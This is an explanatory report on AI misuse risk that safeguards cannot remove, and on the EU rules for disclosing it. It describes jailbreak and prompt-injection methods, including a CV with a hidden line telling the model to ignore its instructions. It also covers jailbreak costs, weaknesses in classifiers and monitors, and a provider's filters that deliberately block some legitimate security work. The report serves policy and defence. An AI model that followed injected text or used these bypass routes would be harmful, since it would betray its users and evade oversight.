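# Disclosure duties and deployment restrictions for AI risks that safeguards cannot eliminate

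## What residual risk is and how disclosure and restriction address it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. The term comes from general risk management. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's AI framework, takes its definition, "risk remaining after risk treatment", from an international standards guide. Companies that build the most capable AI models train them to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but some harmful requests still succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that developers cannot yet fully stop their systems from helping with even familiar and openly harmful requests, such as asking how to commit a crime.

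Law has two main tools for addressing the remaining risk. A disclosure duty requires a provider (the company that develops a model or system and makes it available) to tell a regulator, customers, users or the public about risks, incidents or known gaps, which are safeguard weaknesses the provider has found but not fixed. A restriction power lets a public authority limit, suspend, withdraw or recall a model. Both tools must deal with failures unlike those of ordinary software.

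### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting one token (a small piece of text) at a time. A bypass is any input that gets such a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is a bypass in which the model's own user words requests so that the safeguards fail, for instance by rephrasing a refused question or splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so whoever finds one can share it with people who lack the skill to find one themselves.

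Prompt injection involves a third party. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The recruiter never notices the line, but the model processes it with the rest of the text and may act on it. Here the user is honest and is also the victim. A successful injection can do more harm when the model has tools, such as access to email or files, because the attacker can then use them.

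The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by their aim and counts some prompts that users craft themselves as injections. Classifying the attacks by who carries them out is more useful for law because it shows who needs a warning. A recruiter can act on a warning about an injection flaw, whereas a user attempting a jailbreak would welcome news of a flaw to exploit.

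### The layers of defence

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full range of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Customers first verify their identity, which makes it hard for a banned user to open a new account. A classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, screens each request. Requests that pass go to the main model, which is trained to refuse dangerous ones. A second classifier then checks the request and answer together before the answer is sent. Users who keep sending suspicious requests are suspended, then banned, and in egregious cases reported to the police. The developer also pays a bounty for jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if an amateur could afford them, and retrains its models on the jailbreaks it finds.

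Security engineers call this arrangement defence-in-depth. If three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand would pass all three. That independence is doubtful, though, because a disguise that gets a request past one text classifier may well get it past another trained on similar examples. The identity checks and bans are valuable partly because they don't depend on classifying the text correctly the first time.

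### Why a learned filter has no clean patch

In his title, David C makes a comparison with SQL injection, an older flaw that programmers learned to fix. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command. Using these queries throughout a site removes the cause of the problem.

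That repair can't be made in a language model, because instructions and data arrive as a single stream of tokens and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark some of the text as untrusted, or train the model to give it less weight, but those measures only lower the odds that an attack succeeds. David C points out that blocking known attack phrases does little, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them.

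Jailbreaks persist for a related reason. Programmers can fix ordinary software by rewriting the faulty rule, but a model's behaviour comes from training on examples. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, stresses that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, even one very close to an input in the training set. The same input can also produce different outputs on different days. So when a developer trains a model against a jailbreak, the training covers that example and an unknown range of similar inputs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need specific examples of failure before they can train against them, and attackers keep finding new ones.

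Frequent updates are of limited help. *AI Insights* warns that language models are "not given to the overnight patching cycles" of general software, while the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its models every 24 hours. Even if daily updates are realistic, each one addresses attacks that have already happened. *AI Insights* adds that safeguards rarely transfer fully from one version of a model to the next, so a new release can reopen a gap that the provider had closed. Stricter filters also tend to refuse more innocent requests, which gives providers a commercial reason to limit how strict they make them.

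The problem may not be permanent. David C says only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and Rescorla allows that jailbreaking might eventually become hard, though not soon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the success rates developers report for prompt injection have fallen but remain relatively high. Lawmakers have to plan for the years before any fix arrives, and the history of SQL injection suggests there could be many. Programmers had known of that flaw since the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, and websites adopted better defaults only after a decade of breaches.

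### Putting a size on what remains

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For misuse of an AI model, a simple version is:

residual harm = attempts × share that succeed × average harm per success × (1 − share of harm that detection and response prevent)

Suppose people make one million attempts to misuse a model in a year and the safeguards block 99% of them. Ten thousand attempts succeed, and whether that matters depends on how much harm each success causes. To use invented dollar figures, if each success produces an insulting poem that does $1 of harm, the annual total is $10,000, which is too little to justify a regulator's attention. If one success in ten thousand contributes to a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, the average harm per success is $100,000 and the expected annual total is $1 billion. Monitoring that stops half of that damage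 would reduce the total to $500 million. The block rate is 99% in both cases, so a provider that publishes only the block rate tells readers very little about the remaining risk.

The 99% figure also does not account for attackers who keep trying. Someone with an independent 1% chance of success on each try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. Bans and identity checks exist largely to make that many tries difficult. A universal jailbreak makes the estimate even less accurate, because the success rate rises from 1% towards 100% for everyone who has a copy. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that co-wrote the Clymer paper, notes that after a release more people look for ways around the safeguards and new methods emerge. An estimate made before the release therefore soon becomes outdated.

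Clymer and colleagues handle persistence by measuring safeguards in time. An "attempt" in their model is a whole project, more than two weeks of effort by an amateur with less than $30,000. The expected annual harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of such projects, D the expected damage when one succeeds, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep going, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Safeguards act by delaying p(t). Say a project needs 30 answers from the model, which would take ten days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards costs another twenty. The attacker then reaches on day 30 the chance of success that an unprotected model would have given on day 10, and many will have quit by then. From the result the model subtracts the harm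 that the same people would have done with no AI assistant at all, so that the provider answers only for what its product adds.

A simulation accounts for detection and response. With sample parameters, the risk crosses the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears. The developer allows itself one month to respond by improving the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restricting access, so it has time to spare. That margin depends on the harm being slow. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open. They also call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, which seems right. It is useful because it shows which numbers somebody has to estimate, most of which are not block rates.

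For prompt injection, much of the harm depends on factors outside the model. David C recommends giving a model that handles an outsider's material no more privileges than the outsider would get, so that a system reading strangers' emails cannot also send payments. An injection may still work, but it can do little damage. Williams (2026), in *Unpacking Prompt Injection*, reports a similar test from Pete Luban of the security firm AttackIQ, who considers the risk acceptable when an organisation knows what a manipulated model could affect, how soon anyone would notice and how fast they could shut it down.

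### Who decides that the remainder is acceptable

Even with a good estimate of the risk, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. In the conventional procedure, as described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria and mitigates them until they pass. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, reports that in safety-critical industries a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

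The risk owner for an AI model is usually the provider, and the criteria for acceptable risk are loose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that AI companies' published frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits found in aviation and nuclear power. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models, requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" without saying how much risk that is. The provider must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers (the organisations that use the system in their own work or service) information and, where appropriate, training.

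### Four audiences and a ladder of restrictions

Different audiences can do different things with a disclosure. Regulators can investigate, demand changes or restrict the model, and they need the most detail. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, for example, the Commission may request documentation and information from providers of general-purpose models. Deployers can limit what the model has access to, add their own checks, or decide that a language model is unsuitable for the job. To make these decisions, they need to know which kinds of input are dangerous, but they seldom need the exact wording of an attack. Users can do less, but if they know that an assistant may follow instructions on a web page, they can avoid giving it access to their bank accounts.

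Disclosing risks to the public is difficult because the public includes researchers who might find a remedy, voters and journalists who might press for one, and attackers. Publishing a working jailbreak in full before the gap is closed raises both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Disclosures therefore have to be less detailed for wider audiences. At present, even narrow audiences get too little information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well their mitigations work, and that developers differ widely in what they share.

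Restrictions vary in severity. Under the mildest, the model stays available but the provider must meet conditions, such as keeping a particular filter running or barring a category of use. Staged access gives vetted users a model or capability first, with wider release later or never, which reduces the number of attempts at misuse by shutting out most attackers. Suspension takes the model out of use for a time, as happened to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Withdrawal ends the supply of the model, and recall reaches the copies and services customers already have. Stricter restrictions reduce misuse more reliably but burden honest users more. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* has a similar gradation for general-purpose models, from a structured dialogue with the provider, through requests for mitigation, to a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

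For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, since the provider can switch off access for everyone at once. Recall is close to meaningless for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its parameters and, as Rescorla puts it, nobody can unrelease a model.

Disclosure and restriction go together because each is weak alone. The provider holds the test results, the logs and the count of banned accounts. Without these, a regulator has to guess at most of the terms in the formula, and may suspend a model over a trivial bypass or leave a dangerous one running. Disclosure alone leaves a dangerous model on the market. Even if a provider reports candidly that a universal jailbreak defeats its filters, people can still misuse the model. In its voluntary framework, NIST asks providers to document residual risks so that users know of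 them, and says that deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or imminent, until someone can manage the risk.

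## What safeguard tests show and how bypasses are graded

Testers measure safeguards through red-teaming, which means trying to extract answers that the provider has trained the model to refuse. They record how often they succeed, or how much time or money a success took. In the harm formula, these results mainly help estimate the share of attempts that succeed. They are weaker evidence of the harm per success, because testers usually check whether an answer is specific and on topic, but seldom whether it would work.

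### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards has increased. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert bypassed the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Bypassing the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. Two models are thin evidence for a trend, and biology is one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute found that the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects,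 and that some very recent releases could still be bypassed with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

In a public attack competition, more capable models were hardly any safer, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences. A regulator therefore can't assume that a capable model has good safeguards, or that a provider with strong biological defences also has strong cyber defences.

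The institute continued to bypass models' safeguards in 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The published result therefore covers an earlier version of the safeguards than the one customers received.

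For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years of work for a single data-centre chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute's human testers still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. If it did so after each round, the institute found new attacks in each later round even though the earlier ones were blocked.

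### One test for four companies' models

Expert hours are hard to compare across companies because the experts, the requests and the definition of success all vary. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tried to hold these constant by running the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

The team assembled 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. It drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand from combinations that tend to work. The team tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each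 attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on all 72. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
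| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

The $58 figure is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and it assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and runs cheap tests before thorough ones, without counting near-copies of the same idea as separate jailbreaks. On that basis, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, prices that would still deter almost nobody.

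Biology is the exception. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and expert-built attacks produced none for Grok 4.5 either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, is wrong on this point, or at least badly worded, because it states that an attack on Grok 4.5 costing $58 worked in every domain tested.

The $14,200 figure for the two strong models is a minimum, and Timm and colleagues give the same one for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 on biology. Because it is identical for such different products, it mostly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. The real cost for Claude Fable 5 might be anywhere from $15,000 to more than any attacker could pay.

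The comparison shows that two of the four companies sell models without defences that their competitors already use. This helps a regulator, because those companies can't argue that the problem is technically insoluble.

### What a clean test proves

FAR.AI's test found no failures in Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Before the model's launch, testers had also spent thousands of hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Such results can support only limited conclusions, for statistical reasons.

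Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After 1,000 clean attempts, p could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, 3,000 of the million attempts a year imagined earlier would succeed. Testers would need three million attempts without a safeguard failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

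Timm and colleagues use this bound to calculate their minimum cost. They tested 1,000 random attacks, so under this bound up to 0.3% of the attacks in the space they sampled could be universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. In a space of 100 million attacks, that is up to 300,000 working jailbreaks, although many would be variations on a few ideas.

The bound also assumes that testers recognise successes. FAR.AI used automated judges, and when its staff checked 600 responses by hand, the judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those errors are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The staff found real successes only in responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in those from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the miss rate for the best-defended models is unknown.

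*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, two models from the same developer, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Every apparent success was judged a second time, which removes false alarms but can't recover successes that the first judge missed.

### Attackers who learn

Independence between attempts is the assumption most likely to fail. Real attackers drop methods that fail and refine those that partly work, so their chance of success rises with practice, whereas the formula holds it constant.

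In a hypothetical case, someone with a constant 0.1% chance of bypassing a safeguard on each attempt has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. If the person learns from failures and the chance per attempt doubles after every 100 of them, the figure rises to about 96%. A test of 1,000 random attempts could easily find no bypasses and miss this danger, because it measures only the starting rate.

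FAR.AI's own figures support the same conclusion. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer built. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer designed a single set of attacks for all the models rather than adapting them to each one. Because of the cost, Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live model and adjust to its responses, and they acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The clean result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore covers the kind of attack least likely to break them.

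Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate the gap. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing before launch, while FAR.AI found none. These results are compatible because FAR.AI tested the released model, after OpenAI had blocked the attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas the institute's experts could invent new ones.

Testers can also violate independence in the other direction. If 1,000 attempts are ten small variations on each of 100 ideas, and the variations succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 100 independent attempts, and the upper bound is closer to 3% than 0.3%.

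The thousands of hours spent on Claude Fable 5 can't go into the formula, because an hour of expert work is not an independent trial, but they can be compared with earlier results. The institute's hardest published case in 2025 took a little over seven hours, so thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works broadly, are decent evidence that the safeguards had become much harder to defeat. This evidence applies to testers of that skill who were looking for a universal jailbreak with the techniques of that time. It tells us little about narrow jailbreaks, and an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to the model in June 2026.

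Prompt injection needs a different kind of test from FAR.AI's, in which the attacks came from the user in a plain chat and the models had no access to email, files or other tools. If David C of the National Cyber Security Centre is right that injection may never have a complete fix, a test in which no injection succeeds gives little more than an estimate of the odds of a successful attack on the day of the test. A company that deploys an AI assistant would learn more from Luban's test, which starts from a model that an attacker has already manipulated.

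### What no filter can do

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a better filter would not completely solve the problem, because no filter generalises perfectly from its training examples and attackers can always look for inputs it gets wrong. Rescorla makes much the same argument about models. The CNAS argument is informal and does not estimate how many such inputs there are or how hard they are to find, though CNAS thinks developers can make them very hard to find.

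A stricter limit applies if the filter's only input is the text of the request. Suppose 1,000 people send word-for-word the same request to find a flaw in a piece of software. Of these, 990 maintain the software and ten want to break into it. Because their requests are identical, the filter blocks the same share of attackers and maintainers on average. To stop nine of the ten attackers, it has to turn away 891 maintainers. More training data or a larger filter doesn't change this.

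The limit disappears once the provider knows something besides the text, such as who the user is. Anthropic reasons similarly about its cyber filters for Claude Fable 5. It divides requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission, is high-risk dual use. The same work can be legitimate or criminal, depending on who does it and under what authorisation. Until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who its users are, it expects to block such requests from everyone. It also blocks many requests that it considers low-risk so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models. As a result, security professionals have some legitimate requests blocked.

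Filters are also weaker when they are smaller and less capable than the model they guard. The AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model may then be easier to attack, because it can understand exchanges that its monitor cannot. Timm and colleagues recommend monitors that read the main model's reasoning or its internal activity. This narrows the gap between the model and its monitor, but it doesn't help distinguish between two people who send the same words for different purposes.

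### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If some bypasses will always get through, providers and regulators need a way to tell trivial ones from emergencies. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the practitioner newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares jailbreaks to ordinary software flaws, where security teams use a common scale, the CVSS, to decide which to fix first. No such scale existed for jailbreaks when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July 2026, after the model was back on sale.

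The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does one success take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | No gain over existing tools, in which case the grading stops at CJS-0 |
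| Breadth | On how many different targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Once someone has the technique, how much effort and skill with language models does a working attack take? | The model does most of the work | The user has to do most of it |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

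Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, and depends on whether a jailbreak's output would help a professional or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to professional hackers but takes rare skill to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability score because the attacker still needs hacking expertise to pick out the results that work.

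The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which judgement can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others that are still open. Some provision like this is necessary because adding the scores can understate a jailbreak's severity. A narrow, difficult technique could score low on three axes and still reveal an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

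### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging component for Java programs, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding this vulnerability. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool can find it, the jailbreak would get a serious grade. The same behaviour today would be graded CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

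Anthropic compares what a jailbreak lets attackers do with what existing tools already let them do, because it wants to measure the real-world risk that the jailbreak adds. This approach also helps defenders, who spend much of their time looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same knowledge, and it says the US government has long shared this view. If many widely available models can find a flaw, blocking Claude Fable 5 from finding it would hinder defenders, while attackers could still find it with another model. Anthropic therefore tries to block only "high-uplift" searches, which look for flaws that other widely available models would not easily find.

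Grading a jailbreak by what it adds beyond other available models is a sound way to decide whether to restrict one model, because suspending that model achieves little if five others will do the same job. But it is a poor way to track whether the overall danger is growing. Suppose five companies release models that can find a new class of vulnerability, and someone jailbreaks all five. Each jailbreak adds almost nothing beyond the other four and could be graded CJS-0, although attackers now have five ways to do something that was impossible a year earlier. The grades fall as rival models catch up, even though the owners of vulnerable software are in more danger than before.

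A jailbreak's grade also depends heavily on whether the grader counts a rival's model as it behaves with its safeguards on or once jailbroken. If the grader counts jailbroken models, any capable model that costs $58 to break lowers the grade of jailbreaks in everyone else's models, so the weakest safeguards on the market set the standard for all.

Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing against a baseline of no AI assistant at all, which a competitor's release doesn't change. A regulator could reasonably ask for both measures, and for any CJS grade to come with its date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison. Without the date and list, nobody can tell whether a grade fell because the provider fixed something or because the rest of the industry caught up.

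### Who does the grading

The rule against lowering a grade offers less protection than it appears to, because it applies after the grader has scored the four axes, and those scores are matters of judgement. A provider that wants a low grade can decide that existing tools would have done nearly as well and score capability at zero, which ends the grading.

Providers have reason to want bypasses graded as less severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They also report that companies often grade submissions by unpublished criteria, and that a flaw rated most severe at one company might count for little at another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers,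 and has an interest in outside findings carrying more weight, but the providers' incentive is clear even without the paper's account.

A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets full marks once it is public. This makes sense as a measure of risk, since fewer attackers can use a secret jailbreak. But it also means that a provider can keep a grade low by keeping researchers quiet, and that a leak could turn a modest grade into a serious one with no change to the model.

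Anthropic developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it because outsiders can at least dispute a grade when the criteria are published. They would add an appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to sign off whenever the company overruled the expert, and the number of times this happened would be published. Eventually, they want an independent body to grade jailbreaks for the whole industry. CNAS would give the US government a role in assessing severity and deciding how strongly to respond.

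An outside grader would also be better placed to handle the moving baseline. Scoring capability gain requires knowing what rival models can do, including unreleased ones, and which jailbreaks their makers have not disclosed. Anthropic can test what its competitors sell, but it has no right to see their unpublished test results. A government body with access to several companies' results could compare them directly.

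## What the law requires providers to disclose

Most of the laws now in force set no deadline for a provider to disclose a serious jailbreak that no one has yet used to do harm. The European Union, California and New York have written reporting duties for advanced AI, but nearly all of those duties begin only after an injury, a breakdown or some other loss. The main exceptions are a voluntary European code and the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

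### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models that many systems run on. It binds any provider that sells in the Union, wherever the provider is based, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a listed sensitive use. Recruitment is on the list, so the CV-scoring tool in the earlier example would be high-risk.

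Article 9 leaves the provider to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. According to VDE, a German engineering and standards association, a provider that finds the risk acceptable documents it and describes it in the instructions for use; otherwise, the provider may not sell the system. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, links the phrase "acceptable residual risk" to the principle of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. If regulators adopt this reading, a provider could lawfully sell a system with a known gap that would be disproportionately expensive to close.

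*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the same article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through "the provision of adequate technical information". The reference to information matters for prompt injection, because a warning may be the most useful measure left when design can't remove a flaw.

*Article 13* requires providers to give that warning. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. A provider that knows hidden text can change a CV's score must therefore disclose this, even if no candidate has tried it. This is the clearest statutory duty to disclose a known gap. However, the article sets no deadline for revising the instructions when a gap is discovered after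 the sale.

Article 15 mainly requires providers to build systems well. Systems must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what a system does. The article's own disclosure rule covers only accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues find the article's treatment of robustness narrow because it focuses on technical faults and remedies such as backup systems.

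Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must correct it immediately and tell deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately inform the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, even if no harm has occurred. But EU product law defines a product "presenting a risk" as one whose danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. A provider could therefore argue that a new jailbreak is part of a residual risk it has already accepted. Regulators will have to decide how much worse than the provider assumed a gap in safeguards must be before Article 20 applies.

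Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and an incident counts only if it involves harm. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

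The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 has little to apply to before then.

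Systems already on sale by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a CV-scoring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 13 for years. Replacing its underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether routine retraining would. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

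### General-purpose models

The duties for providers of general-purpose models, set out in Articles 53 and 55, took effect in August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the act, the maximum is €15 million if that is higher.

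Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must run adversarial tests on such a model, document the results and mitigate the risks.

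The third item in the article's list, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines serious incidents by their consequences, so a jailbreak that has hurt nobody isn't one. If a provider's own testers break the safeguards, it must record the result, but Article 55 doesn't require it to send that result to anyone unasked.

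### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Under *Article 55*, providers that don't sign must either follow a European harmonised standard or show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

The AI Office can accept that a provider followed the Code and still find that it broke the law. According to the omnibus's recitals, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would require the regulator to assume compliance until it proved otherwise. Lawyers disagree about how much protection signing the Code gives. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it does create the presumption, but the European Union's own text is the better authority.

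The Code's main disclosure document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the provider gives to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The report describes the model, the tests, and the safeguards with their limitations, and includes reports from any independent evaluators. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office should therefore learn of known safeguard gaps relevant to any of these risks even if nobody has been harmed.

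The report must also justify the provider's decision to go ahead. Before testing, the provider defines levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It then compares the model with those levels, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and later improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withhold the model. The provider must also name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider fills all four roles and sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so the report lets the AI Office examine the company's reasoning but doesn't give it a common standard to judge by.

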